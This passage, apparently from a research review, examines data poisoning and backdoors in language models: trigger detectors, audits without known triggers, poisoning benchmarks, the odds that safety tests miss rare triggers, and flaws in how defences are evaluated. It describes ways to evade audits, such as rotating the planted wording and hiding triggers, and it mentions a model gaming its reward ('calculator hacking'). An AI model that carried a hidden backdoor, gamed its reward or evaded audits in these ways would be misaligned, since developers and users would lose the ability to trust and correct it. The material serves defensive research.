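$$\text{EMD}\big(M(p),\, M(p+x)\big) > \epsilon.$$

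EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. In an invented example, the model refuses the probe in identical words all ten times, but refuses only three times when the user's message follows it. If every compliant answer is 0.8 away from a refusal, the EMD is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. A harmless message would leave the EMD close to zero.

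Yi and colleagues choose the one of ten candidate probes whose answers vary least, which is usually one that the model refuses nearly every time. They tested BEAT on Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo models fine-tuned on poisoned data, and on five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning. The average AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input with a trigger scores higher than one without, was 99.6%. At a threshold where 5% of untriggered inputs caused an alarm, BEAT caught every triggered input. ONION's average AUROCs were between 78% and 89%.

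BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99% when Yi and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three, probably because adding the message to another request changes that structure.

As with data filters, a 5% false-alarm rate could still be a problem, since a service that received a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, and the high AUROC suggests that accuracy need not fall much, at least for triggers like those in the tests.

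BEAT detects a backdoor only through its effect on refusals. A trigger that makes the model praise a product or reveal its system prompt may leave the answer to the probe unchanged. Yi and colleagues say the method makes no assumptions about the type of trigger, which is roughly true, but it does make the strong assumption that the trigger affects refusals.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions instead of its inputs. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage. A company can run commands in an isolated environment, allow only those on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures would work even against triggers that look like ordinary file paths, which a company cannot remove from the input without making the agent less useful. They protect much less when the harm is in the text the agent writes, such as a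 biased recommendation or a subtle flaw in a program.

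## What ordinary safety tests miss in a poisoned model

A standard safety benchmark gives a model a set of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. A model with a backdoor can refuse all of them, because none contains the trigger. Even a much larger test of ordinary prompts may not include a rare trigger. With an audit method from October 2026, an auditor can find some poisoned models without knowing the trigger, but needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the attacker's target.

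### A perfect score with a working backdoor

When Li and colleagues re-ran BackdoorUnalign, they tested each model on 50 harmful requests, with and without the long trigger passage. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model complied with 64% of the requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent, so a developer who tested it only without the trigger would have given it a perfect score.

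Both figures are rough. Li and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal word such as "sorry" as compliance, so some of the answers in the 64% may have been useless to an attacker. With only 50 requests, a model that complied 5% of the time would still score zero in about one test in thirteen, but the gap between the two figures is far too large to be chance.

The score without the trigger also doesn't show whether a repair has worked. Retraining on refusals nearly removed the backdoor from one of two instruction-tuned models and left it working in the other, but compliance without the trigger stayed at zero in both.

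*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) therefore reports triggered and clean ASR separately, using the same harmful requests for both. Combining them would hide the difference between a backdoor and a general loss of refusals. In a test with 950 harmful requests without the trigger and 50 with it, the Qwen model would comply with 32 of the 1,000, or 3.2%. An unpoisoned model that complied with 3.2% of harmful requests, with or without the trigger, would get the same score.

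Researchers can measure the triggered rate because they planted the trigger, but other testers don't know what it is. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples then teach it to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase comes first. It still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as before, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice the change. Even then, a safety benchmark might not count the behaviour as harmful.

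### The odds of meeting a trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of natural prompts, the chance that a random test of $n$ prompts contains it at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including it.

| How often the trigger occurs | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
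| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Even when the trigger appears, the model may not misbehave. If it does so 64% of the time, the chance that 1,000 prompts produce even one bad answer drops to about 6%. A tester would need about 47,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A service handling a million prompts a day would produce about 64 bad answers daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

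This arithmetic applies only to triggers that ordinary users type by accident. If only the attacker knows the trigger, it will almost never appear in ordinary use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a trigger may depend on several turns of conversation, a date, permission to use a certain tool, or a stored memory that the test environment lacks. Testing with more ordinary prompts would not help in those cases.

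Large companies can run bigger tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts them off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, or one conversation in 33,000. The backdoor in the example above produces a bad answer to 0.0064% of prompts, which would exceed that threshold.

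Williams and colleagues say their method leaves two problems: collecting enough conversations and recognising misbehaviour in them. With poisoning, recognising misbehaviour may be harder, because a reply that recommends the attacker's product can look normal. The method's estimates can also be far off. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, but the actual rate was 35.2.

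Another option is to extrapolate from a small test. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $p_i$ that each query produces the bad behaviour, even if it did not do so when first tried. They convert this into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_{(n)} + b,$$

where $\psi_{(n)}$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line gives a forecast for much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

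Forecasting a model's failures from a small sample of queries works if the riskiest queries in that sample resemble those in a larger one. A precise backdoor probably breaks this assumption, because the model's responses to prompts without the trigger don't show how it behaves when the trigger is present. The forecast would then cover the model's ordinary failures but miss the planted one.

A similar difficulty affects RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They observe that automated red teaming can find failures without showing how common they are, and that random sampling, which does give their frequency, finds too few of the rare ones. RareTrap generates prompts at random, keeps those with the most severe results, searches near them for prompts with worse results, and repeats. If one prompt in ten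 passes each step, five steps reach results with a probability of one in 100,000.

Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to study excessively long and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Those behaviours come in degrees, so each step brings the search closer. A backdoor that does nothing until the whole trigger is present would give the search no direction to follow.

### Poisoning models on purpose to compare them

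Researchers who poison a model themselves know the trigger, so they can test how susceptible the model is to a given attack. The test doesn't show whether somebody has already poisoned a particular copy.

*PoisonBench* compares 22 models, most with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in eight scenarios. In four, the attacker wants the model to mention a certain company, politician or political issue. In the other four, the attacker wants the trigger to make the model's answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions. The poison makes up 3% of the data in the first group and 5% in the second.

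The benchmark compares each poisoned model with one trained in the same way on clean data. If $f$ is how often a model mentions the target, the two scores are

$$\text{Attack success} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{reference}}, \qquad \text{Stealth} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{reference}}|.$$

Average attack success for the mention attacks ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Most poisoned models stayed within two points of the reference when the trigger was absent. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 series but less vulnerable in the Yi series.

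These scores come from preference learning, where a model trains on pairs of better and worse answers, usually after supervised fine-tuning. An appendix repeats the mention attacks at the fine-tuning stage for three models:

| Model | Attack success in preference learning | Attack success in supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9 | 96.7 |

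Phi-2 looks almost immune in PoisonBench's main ranking but is highly vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data. PoisonBench even suggests that attacks during fine-tuning may work too well to be useful for ranking models. A good score in the main ranking is therefore little reassurance to a developer worried about poisoned instruction-tuning data.

The choice of trigger can matter as much as the choice of model. In one preference-learning attack on Llama-3-8B, success was 5.6 points with one trigger and 96.6 with another. Approximate triggers sometimes worked too. The exact phrase lowered one model's helpfulness by 48 points, and six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19. A tester who guesses something close to the trigger might therefore see a weak effect, but might also see none, as with the precise backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

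Sun and colleagues built the PoisonForge benchmark around three writing tasks: composing a poem from a title, writing a story from a list of facts, and expanding a short summary of an event. The attacker wants the model to insert an animal, place, name or year without needing a trigger. The team fine-tuned 12 models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones.

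On the poem task, the attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. With the attacker's best set-up for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and was 91.5% at its highest. The average was 22% for expanding summaries and 12.3% for writing stories based on facts, two tasks that leave less room for unrelated content. Model size made no significant difference. Mentioning the target five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

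Some models learned a general rule from the poison. In one set-up, the 10 poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39 different years. A tester searching only for the original seven would miss most of the effect.

The poisoning barely changed scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The average difference from the original models was one percentage point, and 16 of the 36 scores went up. Any request for a poem could reveal the behaviour, but these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the model never writes one. Even a test that included requests for poems would have to check whether the same country kept appearing.

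### Auditing a model without knowing the trigger

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), by three of the PoisonForge researchers, uses this repetition to detect poisoned models. The auditor must be able to send prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. The auditor also needs the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, and a list of tasks with sample prompts. The list in the paper had 141 tasks and 4,229 prompts. The auditor does not need the weights, the training data or a clean fine-tuned model.

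The audit first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. For each prompt, the base model writes up to 64 tokens. Both models then read this text, and the auditor compares their predictions for the next token at every position. If $p_f$ and $p_b$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the difference is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_f \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_b \,\|\, m),$$

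where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $D$ is zero when the predictions match. The auditor averages it over each task's prompts and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so the auditor then samples 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks. The auditor searches the fine-tuned model's answers for phrases of up to six words that never appear in the base model's answers, ignoring wording that repeats the prompt. If one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers, the auditor classifies the model as poisoned and names the task.

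The main experiment used 108 poisoned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Sun and colleagues called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and 53 of the models met that threshold.

| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Target task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Poisoning detected when the auditor is told the task | 64 | 49 |
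| Full audit names the correct task | 56 | 45 |

The high detection rate for successful attacks follows partly from the definitions, because the audit uses the same 60% threshold that defines success. Attacks below that threshold can still matter. An attack that made a model insert a company's name into half of its poems would count as unsuccessful, and the audit identified only 11 of the 55 models in the unsuccessful group.

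The audit wrongly flagged only one of 30 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The shortlist is important for keeping this rate low. Searching all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, instead of just the shortlist, flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

Suppose one model in 100 contains a successful attack of this kind, and these detection and false-alarm rates hold. A clean result would reduce the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.16%. A positive result would raise it to about 20%. That would justify examining the model more closely, but not rejecting it.

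Those odds would not apply to attacks outside the audit's assumptions. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Rewording the instructions cut correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it also weakened the attacks. Training on a wider range of ordinary tasks pushed the target out of the top three for most models, though extending the shortlist to ten largely fixed this.

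An attacker who knows the method can vary the planted wording to avoid detection. One attack rotated among five names for the same target, so no single name reached the threshold. An attacker can also choose a word that the base model already uses. The audit could also miss a harmful change without a repeated phrase, such as a consistent political slant.

On the same models, the Microsoft scanner described in the previous section detected backdoors in two of four with an explicit trigger but flagged none of 18 with task-level poisoning. Those 18 had no trigger phrase to reconstruct, although the scanner did recover fragments of the planted content.

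The audit also suggests that task-level poisoning can spread beyond its target. In the PoisonForge experiments, the planted content appeared in less than 0.5% of answers to other tasks on average, but an average over many unrelated tasks can hide a large effect on a few similar ones. Of the 108 audited models, 23 produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers on some other task.

### Three questions behind one safety score

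A single safety score can mix up how a model usually behaves, how easily someone could poison it, and whether someone already has. Each question needs different evidence, gathered at a different point in instruction tuning.

| Question | Evidence | When to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave well on ordinary inputs? | Standard benchmarks and replayed conversations | After each training stage |
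| How easily could someone poison it? | Copies that the developer poisons on purpose | Before the main fine-tuning run |
| Has someone poisoned it? | Comparisons with the base model, trigger searches and training records | Before fine-tuning a downloaded model, after fine-tuning and before release |

How easily a model can be poisoned does not show whether it already has been. Qwen-1.5-14B is easy to poison, but this does not suggest that anyone has tampered with the published version. A model that resists one attack may already contain a backdoor from another.

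The developer should test susceptibility with the training settings planned for the real run, because these can change the result a lot. In the PoisonForge experiments, counting the prompt as well as the answer in the loss lowered average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. Average attack success was about 43% with LoRA but 4.7% when all the weights were trained. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the poison having less influence when more weights change, but the full training also used a learning rate ten times lower. When they later tried full training at different learning rates, 16 of 72 attacks succeeded, all at the higher rate, so full training is not reliably safe.

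The developer should keep the base model, because audits like Localize-and-Detect need it. The developer should run the main audit after fine-tuning on the complete data mixture, since datasets that seem harmless separately can create a backdoor together. They should audit again after any reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a backdoor that was barely noticeable before.

The final test has to cover the whole product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that verifying the model file does not detect poisoned documents, start-up files or tools that the company connects to the model.

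A developer can also run the audit on the copies poisoned for the susceptibility test. If the audit misses a backdoor that the developer planted, a clean result for the real model is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

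## How defences are tested and why their results often fail to carry over

The people who invent a defence usually choose the attack, the model and the measure for its first test. When other researchers change any of these, the result can change completely. In one set of tests from May 2026, the same repair nearly halved a backdoor's success rate on one model and raised it to 98% on another. Defences depend on their setting, and many of the original tests were too narrow or too small to show this, or lacked an obvious comparison.

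### Old attacks on small pictures

Abad and colleagues recorded how researchers tested each of the 183 defences. Most papers used about three datasets and no more than five attacks. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and none of the top five is newer than 2021. In most of the attacks, the attacker adds a visible pattern to an image and gives the image a false label. Clean-label attacks are rare in these tests, although Abad and colleagues consider them more realistic.

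To find out how much the choice of test matters, the team ran 15 defences against five attacks on three image datasets and four types of model. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing time. A defence's results on small images were a poor guide to its results on larger ones. Metasift, which acts on the data before training, was the only defence that kept the attack success rate at 1% or less and accuracy at a usable level (roughly 66–80%) on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs. On the smaller CIFAR-100 collection, with 1% of the data poisoned, it left an average attack success rate of 22.7% and cut accuracy to 12.3%. PDB and NAD did best on the simple digits of MNIST, but on ImageNet-1K, PDB did not finish within ten hours and NAD ruined the model's accuracy.

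A low attack success rate can also be a sign of a broken model. At a poison rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD cut the attack success rate to zero, but the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on ordinary images) was then only 3.5%. Readers of the original papers often cannot check for this, because only 39% of the defence papers from security conferences reported clean accuracy, while about 80% reported attack success. About 5% of all the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

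Some defences may work better than these experiments suggest, because the team used each one's default settings. The experiments also covered only images. A coloured patch in the corner of a photograph is very different from a trigger that depends on the topic or length of the input, so the rankings can't be used to choose a defence for a chatbot.

Researchers working on language models have kept the habits that led to the narrow tests, and they still commonly use ONION and other defences from 2020 to 2022 for comparison.

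Abad and colleagues recommend making tests more varied, which they consider more important than running more of them. For instruction-tuned models, testing a fourth odd word as a trigger would add little to the first three. Testing a topic or writing style as the trigger would add more, as would testing an attack whose goal is unrelated to harmful requests.

### Defences against attacks from another stage

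Designers normally test a defence against the kind of attack they built it for, but a developer rarely knows which kind to expect. Li and colleagues therefore paired defences with attacks from different stages of fine-tuning. In two of these experiments, they planted a backdoor with BackdoorUnalign and then tried to repair the finished models. One experiment used Antidote, which prunes weights that seem to contribute to harmful answers. The other used Safe LoRA, which aligns suspicious updates with the model's safety training.

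The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with before and after the repair.

| Model | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, without trigger | Safe LoRA, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion, base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, base | 64% → 98% | 4% → 88% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 84% → 44% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 70% |
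| Qwen, 4 billion, base | 70% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 4% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote changed the triggered rate by an average of 0.4 percentage points across the five models, but the rate fell by 40 points on one model and rose by 34 on another. A paper should therefore report the worst result next to the average.

After Antidote, compliance with the trigger rose from 64% to 98%, but compliance without it rose more, from 4% to 88%. The model had lost nearly all its refusals and the trigger hardly mattered, so the rise to 98% does not mean that Antidote strengthened the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that pruning removed weights the model needed for normal behaviour. Their test checked only for refusal words, so nonsense from a badly damaged model would also count as compliance, and the true share of useful harmful answers could be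 well below 98%.

Safe LoRA did less damage and helped on four of the five models, but it had little effect on an adapter backdoored with LoRATK, an attack that spreads through shared LoRA adapters. It lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4 percentage points, and in one of the four tests it made no difference. Li and colleagues think safety training leaves little trace in the parts of the network that this adapter changes, so Safe LoRA has no clear direction to follow there.

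Applying a defence in advance did not help against EmbedX, an attack that alters the vectors that represent certain tokens. Li and colleagues tested three such defences, Vaccine, RepNoise and a similar method, on three models with three triggers each. The triggers worked every time in 24 of the 27 combinations, and 98% of the time in the other three.

Nobody designed Vaccine or RepNoise to stop EmbedX, so these results do not show that the original papers were wrong. They do show that a developer cannot infer broad protection from a defence's success against one kind of attack. Every defence paper should test at least one attack from a stage the defence was not built for, and report the result even if the defence fails, so that developers know where they need a second defence.

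### Results from fifty prompts

Several of the zeros in the table come from tests of 50 harmful requests, and a zero from such a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. As with rare triggers, the chance that $n$ requests all miss a behaviour with rate $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, so the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a zero is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A model that gives no harmful answers to 50 requests could still have a true rate of harmful answers as high as 5.8%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs to see no harmful answers in about 300 requests, or in about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

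Results in the middle of the range are uncertain too. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 76%. Safe LoRA's reductions of 10 and 12 points on the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models could easily be due to chance, although its 26-point reduction on Qwen probably was not.

Testing with more prompts would not remove all the uncertainty, because the attack's success also varies between experiments. Li and colleagues used BackdoorUnalign on the 3-billion-parameter base Llama in several experiments, and its reported success rate before any repair ranged from 64% to 96%. That gap is too large to be explained by chance variation in the prompts, so the trained models or the details of the test must have differed. On the instruction-tuned Qwen, the rates ranged from 4% to 56%. In the tests of Antidote and Safe LoRA, that model had hardly any backdoor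 to remove, and Safe LoRA's apparent success, a drop from 8% to 0%, reflects a change on only four prompts.

Abad and colleagues found similar variation when they repeated one image experiment ten times with each defence. Accuracy was usually stable, but attack success varied noticeably for more than half of the defences. Researchers can account for this by training each model several times from different random starting points and reporting the spread of results.

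### A high AUROC with almost nothing caught

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most triggered inputs at a low false-alarm rate. BEAT checks whether a user's message makes the model stop refusing a harmful probe. In the original tests by Yi and colleagues, it had an average AUROC of 99.6% and caught every triggered input at a 5% false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues later tested it on six models poisoned with EmbedX. In the best case the AUROC was 92.6%, but BEAT caught only 1% of the triggered inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

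Both figures can be true because AUROC compares all pairs of clean and triggered inputs, while the catch rate depends on the few clean inputs with the highest scores. Suppose a detector gives every triggered input a score of 0.22. Of 100 clean inputs, 93 score 0.005 and the other seven score 0.25. A random triggered input then has a 93% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one, so the AUROC is 93%. To keep false alarms to five or fewer, the defender has to set the threshold above 0.25, because a lower one would flag all seven of those clean inputs. The detector then misses every triggered input.

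These scores are invented, but their averages, 0.022 for clean inputs and 0.22 for triggered ones, are close to the 0.023 and 0.220 that Li and colleagues measured. A detector that catches only 1% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate can still have an AUROC as high as 95%.

The EmbedX backdoors made models misclassify texts and had nothing to do with refusals, so BEAT had little to detect. More worryingly, BEAT also failed against BackdoorUnalign, the kind of attack it was built for, catching no more than 2% of triggered inputs on any of five models. On two base models the AUROC was 4.2% and 9.9%, so BEAT nearly always rated clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

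Li and colleagues attribute BEAT's poor results to the models' small size and lack of safety training, since BEAT needs a model that reliably refuses its probe. BEAT's original tests used safety-trained models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But this doesn't explain why BEAT did no better than guessing on the instruction-tuned Qwen, which normally refuses harmful requests. However, BackdoorUnalign had barely worked on that model in the tests of Antidote and Safe LoRA. If the same was true here, BEAT may have had no working backdoor to detect.

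Papers on detectors should therefore report the catch rate at a false-alarm rate low enough for a real service, and use enough clean inputs to measure false alarms at that rate. The test with BackdoorUnalign had 50 clean inputs, so the 5% threshold depended on two or three of them.

### Attack success on a model that never refused

Researchers often count an attack on a model's refusals as successful whenever the model complies with a harmful request. Compliance doesn't show that the attack worked if the model would have complied anyway. Li and colleagues measured how two instruction-tuned models responded to 99 harmful requests before and after adding LoRATK's poisoned adapter, using two versions of its trigger.

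| Model and trigger | Complied before | Complied after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, combined trigger | 98.0% | 95.0% | −3.0 |
| Llama, several triggers | 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 |
| Qwen, combined trigger | 1.0% | 90.9% | +89.9 |
| Qwen, several triggers | 2.0% | 89.9% | +87.9 |

The attack greatly changed Qwen's behaviour and made Llama, if anything, a little more cautious, yet by the usual definition of success it worked slightly better on Llama. Li and colleagues note this and say the Llama figure reflects missing safety rather than the attack's effect.

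The starting level also depends on how researchers measure it. In two other experiments by the same team, this Llama model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests before any attack. The requests or the set-up must account for much of the difference, so researchers cannot reuse a starting level from an earlier test. They have to measure compliance with the same requests before the attack, after the attack and after the repair.

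Testing on one collection of requests may still not be enough. When Li and colleagues used BEEAR to repair this Llama model after BackdoorUnalign, the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 4% on one standard collection and by 20.2 percentage points on another. A team that used only the first would have concluded that the repair made no difference.

### What the repair does to a clean model

Papers on repairs usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model lost. The same repair might have lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy just as much, so readers may be wrong to attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes also running every repair on a never-poisoned twin, a model trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poison.

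If $Q$ is accuracy and $D$ is the defence, the two losses are

$$\text{Reported cost} = Q(M_{\text{poisoned}}) - Q(D(M_{\text{poisoned}})),$$

$$\text{Cost to the twin} = Q(M_{\text{twin}}) - Q(D(M_{\text{twin}})).$$

Xu and colleagues call the second loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. They measured both losses on BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite for image models, with eight defences and eleven training runs. The table shows four of the defences. NAD trains the model to imitate another network, and SAU and I-BAU try to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

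| Defence | Reported cost | Cost to the twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the clean model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points. The eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33 points and left the model useless. SAU lowered the clean model's accuracy by nearly twice as much as the poisoned model's, so its reported loss is misleading for a developer who applies it as a precaution.

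Xu and colleagues warn against reading the last column as the true amount of accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. The poisoned models started about 2 points lower than their twins, so some defences had more lost accuracy to recover. They found no way to separate that recovery from the effect of removal, so they report both losses without correction.

BackdoorBench does not allow a poison rate of zero, so most of the twins contained up to ten poisoned images. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if the attack worked on it less than 5% of the time. Using twins with no poisoned images changed the measured result by at most 0.35 points. The evidence comes from small image models, and Xu and colleagues describe their one check on language models as exploratory.

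The control should nevertheless be easy to use for language models. A researcher who planted the poison knows which examples to remove to build an exact twin, which a developer with suspicious data may not know. Where a defence gives stable results, an independently trained clean model works almost as well. Most developers need to know how much accuracy a clean model loses under a method like MB-Defense, which reduced accuracy in its own tests, because most of the models they treat will probably be clean.

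### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can read published defences, and an adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to design an attack that gets past them. Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that defence papers almost never test against such attackers, but by their own count 58% of the papers consider one (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). These figures do not show that the tests were demanding, because a paper is counted if it considers an adaptive attacker at all.

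Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against two attacks they describe as adaptive, one with fewer poisoned examples and one with a sentence-structure trigger. Neither was specific to BEAT, since using fewer examples or a subtler trigger might help an attacker against almost any detector.

A stricter test would give the attacker the exact probe. How realistic this is depends on whether the defender keeps the probe private, and the defender can replace it without retraining anything. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its secret key, and Li and colleagues recommend testing defences the same way. For BEAT, the probe would be the key. A paper should give separate results for a secret probe and a known one, so that a company can see how much the defence's performance depends on keeping the probe secret.

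Experience with other attacks gives good reason to insist on such tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden commands in text that a model reads). The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations.

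That result may overstate the danger for poisoned data. Someone attacking a finished model can try thousands of prompts and learn from each reply. A contributor of training examples usually must submit them once, before training, and may never see the outcome. But a contributor could practise on an open model with a copy of a published defence. In an adaptive test of a data defence, the attacker should therefore know how the defence works and be allowed to practise on similar models, but be limited to contributing examples.

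### Shared test suites

Results would be easier to compare if every team used the same attacks and measures. Three test suites for language models cover different parts of the problem. BackdoorLLM sorts backdoor attacks into four types by how they work. According to Li and colleagues, it is intended to get researchers to test an attack on several models, tasks and types of trigger, and to report how defences perform at the same time.

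ELBA-Bench separates attacks that fine-tune a small part of the model from those that need no fine-tuning, and puts more weight on whether an attack stays hidden. Its measures include clean accuracy, how often the backdoor activates by mistake, how often the model refuses, and how close its answers are in meaning. SafeTuneBed, a toolkit from 2025, focuses on harmful fine-tuning and supports defences that act before, during or after training.

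BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench are more relevant than SafeTuneBed to a developer worried about poisoned instruction data, since SafeTuneBed mainly measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. But neither BackdoorLLM nor ELBA-Bench groups attacks by the stage of fine-tuning when they happen. A researcher who wants to know whether a repair works against a poisoned adapter still has to set up that test separately, as Li and colleagues did.

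Researchers who share a test suite also share its mistakes, such as one that Xu and colleagues found in BackdoorBench. Training usually ends with a much lower learning rate, which helps the model converge and improves its accuracy. For three of the suite's sixteen attacks, the settings schedule the first reduction for epoch 100 or later, but training ends at epoch 100. The reduction therefore never happens, and the models are less accurate than they should be.

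Fine-tuning such a model improves it whether or not it contains a backdoor, so some defences appear to both remove the attack and raise accuracy. With the faulty schedule for an attack called WaNet, three defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points in matching models that had never been poisoned. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

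Of 48 defence papers that cite the suite, thirteen had reused its models without noticing the problem, and two used the affected results to claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy. The correction hardly changed how the defences ranked against each attack, so the suite was still useful for comparing them. Testing an otherwise identical model that had never been poisoned would have exposed the mistake at once.

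### A minimum protocol

A research team could address most of these weaknesses with a fairly small set of experiments. The numbers below are suggestions for testing instruction-tuned models, and some are better supported than others. The figure of 300 prompts follows from the arithmetic above, while three training runs are the fewest that give some idea of how much results vary between runs.

| Part of the test | Minimum |
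|---|---|
| Models | Two families, both of which refuse harmful requests before the attack |
| Attacks | One that switches off refusals, one that uses an ordinary topic to change a harmless-looking answer, and one from a stage the defence was not built for |
| Adaptive attack | One attack by someone who knows the defence, with the attacker's access and secret information stated |
| Repetition | Three training runs for each combination |
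| Clean controls | Three unpoisoned models per family, with and without the defence |
| Prompts | At least 300 with the trigger and 300 without |
| Repairs and training defences | Attack success and accuracy before and after, with the worst case next to the average |
| Detectors | Catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on at least 1,000 clean inputs |
| Reading the answers | A sample sorted into good, wrong, nonsensical and refused |
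| Cost | Running time and memory, compared with no defence |

With two families, three attacks and three runs of each combination, a team would train 18 poisoned models. The adaptive attack adds six and the clean controls another six, making 30 fine-tuning runs. This is realistic for small models, since Li and colleagues did all their experiments on two consumer graphics cards. A defence that changes the training would need roughly twice as many runs, because each model must be trained with and without it.

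Even this would be too much for some teams, and a stricter standard might discourage defence research, which is already harder to publish. Those teams could leave out the second model family and state that their results apply to only one. The clean controls should be the last thing they cut, because they account for only a fifth of the runs and most developers who use a defence will never know whether their model was poisoned.
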